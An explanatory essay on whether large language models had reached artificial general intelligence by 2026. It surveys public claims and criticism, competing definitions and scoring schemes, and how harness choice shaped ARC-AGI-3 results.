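# Have large language models achieved artificial general intelligence? Criteria, errors and fixes

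## What does the claim that AGI has arrived say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad cognitive competence at about the human level. A chess program that beats every human player doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. A machine whose abilities far exceeded those of people would be called superintelligence. Researchers disagree about how many abilities AGI requires, which people to compare it with, and whether it must also learn on the job or cope with the physical world. The dispute over whether AGI has arrived centres on large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. LLMs are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems.

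The term "AGI" is older than large language models (LLMs). As Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a small community of researchers adopted it in the 1990s, when most of their colleagues thought talk of thinking machines was crankish. These researchers expected machines to pass the human level eventually, and one of them, Ben Goertzel, still calls that level an arbitrary point. Companies later took up the term and its meaning drifted, so many people now use it to mean superintelligence or even consciousness. Claims that AGI has arrived also predate 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University made one in a 2023 essay, because the LLMs of that time could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

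### The claims of 2026

Four academics at the University of California San Diego made the most careful version of the claim: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. In February, their article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answered yes. It was an invited Comment in *Nature*, a format for argued opinion, and it rests on argument rather than a new experiment. Erika Johnson, who described the article for the university, summarizes its conclusion as a claim that current LLMs are already AGI by reasonable standards. Chen says that, to the extent that individual people have general intelligence, LLMs have it too. He is therefore comparing LLMs with one person, who forgets things and knows few subjects well. The claim is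 about the models of early 2026, which came months before the system that set off the louder announcements of the autumn.

Asked earlier in the year how close AGI was, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said "70 to 80% there" and that he expected it within the next couple of years, according to R&D World. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here. His standard was modest, requiring only an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia.

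On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra fits the term. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He attached great importance to the model's skill at operating ordinary software on a user's computer. In remarks published by Fortune (2026), he said that AGI had come piece by piece rather than in one big moment, but that it was reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

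Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and its training on 100,000 of Nvidia's own Grace Blackwell chips, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he also promised 400,000 more processors, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called that same day for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. TechSpot (2026) counted this as Huang's second declaration of the year and thought both sounded like attempts to sell chips. A commercial motive would be a reason to ask what evidence supports his claim, though it would not make the claim false.

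*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a body of researchers in the field, found no specific definition, test or threshold of evidence in either man's statement. OpenAI's charter does define AGI, as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the company had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but that it had not happened that way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has dismissed AGI as a poorly defined and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

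Objections came quickly, and they were of several sorts:

- Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected people to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.
- Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge the claim against.
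- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", in words that Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reproduces.
- Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.
- Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn.

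The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle-like test Brockman had cited in Astra's favour, said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

By autumn, much of the talk had moved on to superintelligence. In October Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, which implies that it is not here yet. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) also reports gaps he had listed in April, including learning from new experience, memory and consistent reasoning. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, did state a criterion when he tried Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* he asked whether the model is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and answered "almost". He calls the result jagged, meaning that the model succeeds at hard tasks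 but fails at tasks people find easy. The failures he describes are mostly lapses of taste and judgment, such as a research paper that grew to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and cut nothing. He thinks simple errors and hallucinations (fluent, confident statements that are false or have no source) are no longer the main problem. This is one user's experience with tasks he chose, but it conflicts with the critics' account.

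In November a video clip spread in which Altman seemed to announce AGI. *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, explains that he had said neither AGI nor AI self-improvement has a sharp boundary. When asked whether OpenAI's systems design their successors without human supervision, he said absolutely not.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had worked out with Claude. A day later, the communities around Lean, a language in which computers check proofs step by step, and its mathematical library Mathlib certified the result in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that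 no human yet fully understands the proof. Elon Musk declared on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post named no model and gave no specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to an untrained eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). The proof is evidence of great depth in mathematics, but it does not settle whether AI has the breadth that LeCun disputes.

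Others spoke of superintelligence as still to come. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said it would arrive soon, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI would rather never build it than give up human control, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports. The next day Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports the remark without mentioning any measure of smartness.

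### How the systems work

Developers gather an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "She put the kettle", a trained network gives "on" a high probability and "purple" almost none. A training program then compares these probabilities with the token that followed in the text. If the network gave that token the probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Engineers often convert the average penalty into a figure called perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as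 a choice among eight equally likely tokens. In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI described perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to Free Press Journal.

Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's argument that a next-word predictor could have general intelligence because good prediction takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Opponents reply that the network only recombines patterns from its training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems. The builders cannot settle the dispute by pointing to a design, because they did not program the abilities in, and Bergen says they do not understand why they succeeded.

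After this first stage, the network only continues text. If a user types a question, it may add five more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of alternative answers, until it behaves like an assistant.

A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. They give it problems whose answers a program can check, often in mathematics or coding, let it make many attempts, and adjust its weights to make the kind of text that led to correct answers more probable. The steps help because an LLM produces one token at a time and computes each token from the text so far, including what it has already written. To multiply 37 by 48, the model can write that 37 × 50 is 1,850 and that 37 × 2 is 74, then subtract to get 1,776, instead of having to produce the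 whole product at once.

People usually use a model through a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. When the model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run a program, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model sees next. The harness can also save notes from one session and show them to the model in another, which matters because the model's weights normally stay fixed during use. Brockman told Stratechery that simply having models write things down in a scratchpad had gone much further than seemed reasonable. The harness can greatly affect scores. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's test with one harness and 99.9% with another, which kept the model's reasoning state between requests. Anyone who says that "Astra" is AGI should therefore specify whether they mean the model alone or the model with its harness.

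### Literal meaning and intended meaning

The critics' case concerns mistakes about language, which linguists have long divided into semantic and pragmatic ones. Semantics covers what words literally mean and what follows from them, while pragmatics covers what a speaker means by using those words in a given situation.

Suppose Anna paid for a group dinner and Ben still owes her money. The next day she writes to the group, "Not everyone has paid me back yet." Literally, this means that at least one person has not paid. If Ben concludes that nobody has paid, he makes a semantic error, since her words do not entail that. If he understands the literal meaning but just replies, "Thanks for letting us know," he makes a pragmatic error, because he treats a request for payment as if it were only information.

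Her message also suggests that some people have paid, though she did not literally say so and could add "in fact, nobody has" without contradicting herself. Linguists call this kind of suggestion an implicature. An examiner can detect Ben's semantic error from the sentence and his conclusion alone, but to detect the pragmatic one, the examiner must also know who is writing to whom, and why. A test of an LLM's grasp of intention therefore has to supply a situation, and people may disagree about what the speaker in it meant.

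### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about whether AGI has arrived are often answering different questions: which criterion for AGI is right, whether the models' errors differ in kind from human ones (in type or cause, not only in frequency), and whether engineering fixes remove the errors. A solution removes the cause, so that the error does not return on new inputs of the same type, whereas a mitigation makes the error rarer or less harmful while the cause remains.

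An employer who adopts the definition in OpenAI's charter can call a model AGI if it outperforms people at most jobs, even while accepting that it makes mistakes no person would make and that only constant checking keeps them out of the finished product. Bach could still deny that a model was AGI after it went a year without a mistake, because he objects to how much text and computing power it needs. LeCun's objection about cars and robots would also still apply to a model whose language was flawless.

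Whether the errors can be fixed is also a separate question. An LLM might sometimes add up invoices wrongly, and a program might recalculate every total and send the wrong ones back. The customer would see no more errors, and the engineer could fairly say that the product works. But the program is only a mitigation, because the model still makes the same errors. Its success doesn't show whether those errors resemble those of a tired clerk, whose employer may well use the same kind of check, or whether a machine that needs such a check can count as generally intelligent.

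The critics' argument from errors, by contrast, works only if the errors are of a non-human kind, the fixes leave their causes in place, and the right criterion treats such errors as disqualifying. Chen and colleagues dispute the last condition. They accept that LLMs are an "alien" sort of intelligence but deny that a mind has to work like a human one to be general. But Walsh's remark about the eight-year-old makes sense as an objection only if failure at easy things counts against a system no matter how well it does at hard ones.

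## What would a system have to do to count as AGI?

### Which human sets the standard?

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) gives the common meaning of AGI as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". Applying that definition to a real system requires deciding which human to compare it with. If the tasks are to draft a contract, diagnose a rash, translate a letter from Polish and prove a theorem, a typical adult would do badly at most of them. A tester could instead compare the system with the best specialist for each task, or with an imagined person who has the working competence of all four professions.

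Chen and colleagues object that no individual human could match the best expert in each field or a composite of all experts. A mathematician who can't read Polish does not lack general intelligence, so a definition that excludes her must describe something else. Their criterion is "sufficient breadth and depth" of cognitive abilities, meaning the ability to do well in many areas. They judge what is sufficient by comparison with individual people, whom everyone accepts as generally intelligent.

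Defenders of a higher standard reply that researchers meant AGI to be a demanding term. They want a word for a machine that could take over research, medicine and law, which a machine with the range of one typical adult could not do. The history supports them only in part, since the early AGI researchers expected machines to go beyond people but saw the human level as one point on the way. Anyone is free to reserve the word for the more powerful machine, but a system that falls short of all the experts together may still have the general intelligence of a single person.

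A table on the website Keep the Future Human divides AGI into three levels instead. General-purpose systems at the average human level count as weak AGI, those at expert level in most tasks as partial AGI, and superhuman ones as full AGI. Its examples of weak AGI include OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, so in the weak sense AGI arrived well before OpenAI or Nvidia announced it.

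The main weakness of "sufficient breadth and depth" is that it has no list of areas, no threshold and no test, so two careful people could look at the same results and disagree about whether they suffice. It also has no rule for errors. But its standard is people, who often make mistakes, so an error counts against a system only if it shows that an ability is shallow or missing.

### Valuable work and percentiles

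OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures economic usefulness, which matters to employers, workers and governments. But "most" could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of the wages paid for them. If physical work counts, software without a body would fail at a large part of the world's work, including nursing, building and cooking. The threshold also changes over time, because when software takes over a task, the price of that task tends to fall, and it then makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work.

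*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to defining AGI in terms of money. It cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and points out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without general intelligence.

The charter's definition covers errors only indirectly, through the word "autonomous". A system is hardly autonomous if a person has to check every page it writes, and the checking reduces the value of the work. On this criterion, how much an error matters depends on its consequences, not on whether a human might have made the same mistake. An absurd mistake that any customer would notice and correct in a second does almost no harm, but a plausible mistake in the calculations for a bridge could be disastrous.

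Morris and colleagues also use work as a yardstick, but they grade systems instead of drawing one line. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they consider a system good enough at a task if it could replace human labour there. It need not actually have replaced anyone, because one of their six principles, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists them, is to look at potential and not deployment. Another is to judge what a system can do and not the process behind it. They rate each system by performance and by generality, which is either narrow or general. A general system must also handle what they call metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills. These are the levels of performance:

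| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults or higher |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults or higher |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults or higher |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

To reach the Expert level in translation, a system has to do at least as well as 90% of skilled adults, which is far harder than beating 90% of the population, most of whom don't speak both languages. The grades let people agree on how good a system is even if they disagree about which grade counts as AGI. But a percentile means nothing until someone has chosen the tasks and tested people on them, and Morris and colleagues left the tests to future benchmarks.

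*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their work, proposes a way to collect the human results. Testers would give people and machines the same tasks, instructions and access to tools. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a much easier standard to meet than a comparison with skilled adults, because a system could draft a contract better than nearly everyone in that sample and still rank near the bottom among lawyers.

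The percentile levels set no limit on how often or how badly a system may fail. Suppose one translator makes a few small mistakes on every page, while another translates 199 pages perfectly and then reverses the meaning of the 200th. If their average scores are equal, they have the same percentile rank, although a publisher might trust one and not the other.

### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues propose the most detailed of the criteria that compare machines with people. They count an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The standard is a single adult because they consider the combined abilities of all well-educated people superhuman. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many different tests and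 looking at which results rose and fell together. The theory groups human mental abilities into broad ones, each containing narrower ones.

The team takes ten broad abilities from this map and makes each worth 10 points out of 100. The table shows the team's results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Both are much older than the systems behind the claims of autumn 2026.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
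|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lastingly from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
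| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what others know or believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

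Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and let graders use the best tests available at the time, rather than supplying a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. A high score on an existing test usually isn't enough, because developers may have trained the model on similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise graders to reword questions or use new ones. This flexibility makes the method harder to game, but two graders may reach different totals for the same system.

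Unlike the other criteria so far, this one gives points for avoiding a specific error. Avoiding hallucinations is worth 4 of the 10 points for memory retrieval, and both models got none. The penalty is small, since a system that hallucinated freely but got full marks for everything else would score 96%. Reading comprehension and theory of mind, which together are worth 5 points, cover mistakes about meaning and intention.

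The team also warns against "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. A model that can't store new memories may instead reread a very long record of earlier work each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds create an illusion of generality. A grader who follows their approach would therefore not credit a model with long-term memory just because its harness saves notes for it, although the result may look much the same to the user.

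*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it can do the tasks only when someone prompts it. The definition still clearly excludes the systems that the team tested in 2025, because it requires a machine to match an educated adult across the whole range of abilities.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with the 16 in a standard version of the theory and finds that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, including touch, smell and the control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues did this deliberately, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. A robot's failure to drive a car or clear a table would therefore not directly lower its score.

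Many educated people would also fall short of 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents mastery of everything they test, not just a college degree. One of their sample questions is to find the value of *k* for which the integral of *kx*e^(−2*x*) from zero to infinity equals 1. Many graduates could not work out that the answer is 4, and some could not keep a beat, which is another tested skill. Chen and colleagues' objection to standards that exclude real people therefore applies here too, though with less force than to a composite of all experts.

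### What an average hides

Adding up ten scores of up to 10 points each is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of ten percentages, so a machine that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth gets 90% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, with long-term memory storage as the missing ability, and say that such a machine would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

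The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The same machine scores 0% by this measure, because a single zero makes the product zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, penalizes low scores above zero even more. The table shows how the overall score changes as the weakest ability improves and the other nine stay at 100%.

| Weakest ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
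|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 91% | 79.4% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the arithmetic mean with a measure that combines all of these. For *n* abilities with scores *s*, Fourati uses this family of means:

AGI(*p*) = (the average of the *n* values of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

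The number *p* controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this average, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, which is less than half the total Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5.

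Some of the intermediate figures depend on how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces each zero with one millionth so that the formula still works. Using a replacement value a thousand times smaller would halve the 16% without any change in the model.

Fourati supports the new measure by noting that it comes closer than the arithmetic mean to the models' scores on some hard tests. GPT-5 solved about 10 to 18% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version of the model, and GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on a reasoning test called BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because a model's score on these tests depends on how hard their designers made them, so a match with a score on another scale may be a coincidence.

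Fourati's better argument is that mental abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory limits reasoning, and nobody can make up for a complete lack of memory by knowing more history. But a strict mean, such as the geometric mean, treats every ability as essential. A deaf person might score 0% on auditory processing and so get 0% overall, although deaf people don't lack general intelligence. Choosing a mean therefore can't settle how much a gap matters. Someone first has to judge, without a formula, which abilities a general intelligence doesn't need.

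*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and takes a system's worst result in each family. To reach a given level, the system must pass a separate threshold in every family, so a high score in one can't make up for a low score in another. Using the worst result also exposes gaps within a single ability that an average could hide, such as when a model solves olympiad geometry but miscounts pens. The levels can also limit how much performance may drop when testers alter the tests, which makes reliability part of the definition. However, the paper's "AGI" level requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement, which is closer to what others call superintelligence than to the ability of an educated adult.

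### Measures without a human yardstick

Two older proposals avoid the question of which human to use by defining intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts, whether a program, an animal or a person. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

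Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent, and π is the agent itself. Mathematically, π is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
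- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them, whereas a long random string has high complexity.
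- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor.

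The formula distinguishes broad ability from narrow skill. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it earns rewards in a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that only records which actions have led to rewards in the past would score higher, since that method works at least a little in almost every environment.

However, the formula has a serious gap as a criterion for AGI because it sets no threshold. Legg and Hutter do not know how a human would score, and they suggest that some learning programs might score about as well. Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Changing the theoretical computer that defines program length can also change which of two agents scores higher, although Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses the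 score to define progress formally, points out that two agents with similar scores may be good at quite different things.

The formula accounts for errors through V rather than a separate term. Because V is an expected value, an agent that gets the full reward in half of its attempts and nothing in the others scores 0.5 in that environment. Failures in simple environments lower the total score most, where "simple" means that a short program can describe the environment, as in a game where the player only has to alternate between "up" and "down". A child can easily find her way around a kitchen, but describing it would take a very long program, so this weighting does not necessarily support critics who point to mistakes on easy tasks. How the agent succeeds does not affect its score. Legg and Hutter say that even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would be highly intelligent if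 it worked in enough environments.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects exactly this indifference to how a system gets its skill. A developer with unlimited data can buy as much skill as she likes at a given task, so skill alone says little about how the system will cope with a new one. For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system gains new skills from its priors and its experience, when the tasks are worthwhile and involve something unfamiliar. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts to learn it. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

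Intelligence = the average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ prob(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the person measuring places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, the series of examples and feedback given to the learner. The sum includes only curricula that end in success, each weighted by its probability. GD is the generalisation difficulty, a number from 0 to 1 that is high if the final test requires much more than the training and the system's starting knowledge supply. P is the amount of relevant prior knowledge, and E is the amount of relevant new information the learner receives during the curriculum.

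Suppose two systems learn the same task, with ω and θ both set to 1, GD at 0.5 and P at 0.2. One learns quickly and needs an E of 0.3, so it scores 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. The other learns less from each example and needs an E of 0.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5. Unreliable learning also lowers the score. If the slower system reaches the required skill in only half of its training runs, it scores 0.25. Errors after learning matter only if they keep the system below θ, which the person measuring has to choose. Chollet defines skill as an average over many tests, but he also allows using the worst result instead, and then a single bad run could keep a system below θ.

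Chollet's definition resembles Bach's complaint about how much text the models need, but it is less severe because it counts only knowledge relevant to the task as a prior. A model that has read a million recipes gets almost full credit for learning a new board game, while one that has read a million similar games gets much less.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's relies on the length of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. It also has no threshold for AGI, and its results depend on which tasks the tester includes. Chollet does not claim that it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. An old lawyer who is slow to learn new software may still give better advice than a quick student. For practical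 use, Chollet built ARC, a set of puzzles that require only the basic notions of objects, goals, counting and geometry that he believes people are born with. The ARC Prize test that Brockman cited descends from ARC.

### Have the definitions moved?

Critics accuse AI companies of weakening the definition of AGI until their products meet it, while those who think AGI has arrived say the critics adopt a new definition whenever a machine meets the old one.

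The charge of weakening the standard for AGI is partly fair to OpenAI, because Brockman announced the AGI era without showing that Astra met the condition in the company's charter. Huang's standard of a billion-dollar app is even lower, since one lucky product could meet it. The charge is less fair to Chen and colleagues. Comparing systems with individual people is close to what the early AGI researchers had in mind, and in 2023 Morris and colleagues included a level for systems about as good as an unskilled human. Popular usage has meanwhile moved towards a higher standard, superintelligence.

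The charge that critics change their criteria once machines meet them is older than language models. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that each time someone got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking. She called this the "AI effect". Legg and Hutter give two more examples, remembering numbers and doing arithmetic. People once regarded both as hallmarks of intelligence, and some intelligence tests include them, but they are now trivial for a machine.

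Chollet answers that the critics were right about chess, even if they could not explain why. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program's skill does not show that the program can learn other things, because the general intelligence belonged to the programmers. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn many new ones. This is a good defence for someone who stated a learning criterion in advance, as Chollet did in 2019, but not for a critic who accepted skill as the standard until a machine had it. Walsh's prediction that people will find trivial things Astra cannot do is not a criterion, because people may find such things for any system, however capable.

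Researchers can replace a test of intelligence without changing what they mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although they can check for only a limited number of patterns. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct an orderly sequence that passed them all. Similarly, researchers can introduce harder puzzles after developers have trained for the old ones, but they should explain why the old puzzles no longer measure intelligence.

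Publishing a definition before the results come in offers some protection against both charges. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed their ten abilities and the points for each in October 2025, when they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Gary Marcus, who later dismissed Huang's announcement, is a co-author, so a leading critic has put his name to a standard that a machine could meet. The protection is incomplete because graders still choose the tests and could choose easier or harder ones once they know which system they are grading.

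## How do current systems measure up to these criteria?

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet's criterion, the efficient learning of new skills, has the most direct test. ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of his original ARC puzzles, is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try actions to see what they do, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win, changing the plan when something unexpected happens. The ARC Prize Foundation calls these abilities exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The games require only the basic notions that Chollet believes people are born with, so knowing a lot of facts helps little.

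ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the foundation measures efficiency. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and the foundation took the median number of actions for each level among the players who finished it. If that median is 40, a system that finishes in 20 actions needed half as much experience of the game as a typical successful player. A system that stumbles on the solution after 400 actions also finishes the level, but much less efficiently. People who never finished a level don't count towards its median, so the baseline is probably stricter than the average person's performance.

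The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only its own notes during a game. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The table shows the scores at each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

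| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher using the adapter with no reasoning effort than using the Standard harness with the highest reasoning effort. A likely explanation is that a model using the Standard harness has to work out again whatever it didn't write down, so the score partly measures how well it takes notes. The costs fit this explanation, since the best Standard run cost about $26,000 and the best adapter run about $19,000. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used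 49% fewer tokens.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the two features had also raised the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

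ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions. Someone who prefers the higher figure can reply that human players don't lose their train of thought between moves. Which figure to use depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system.

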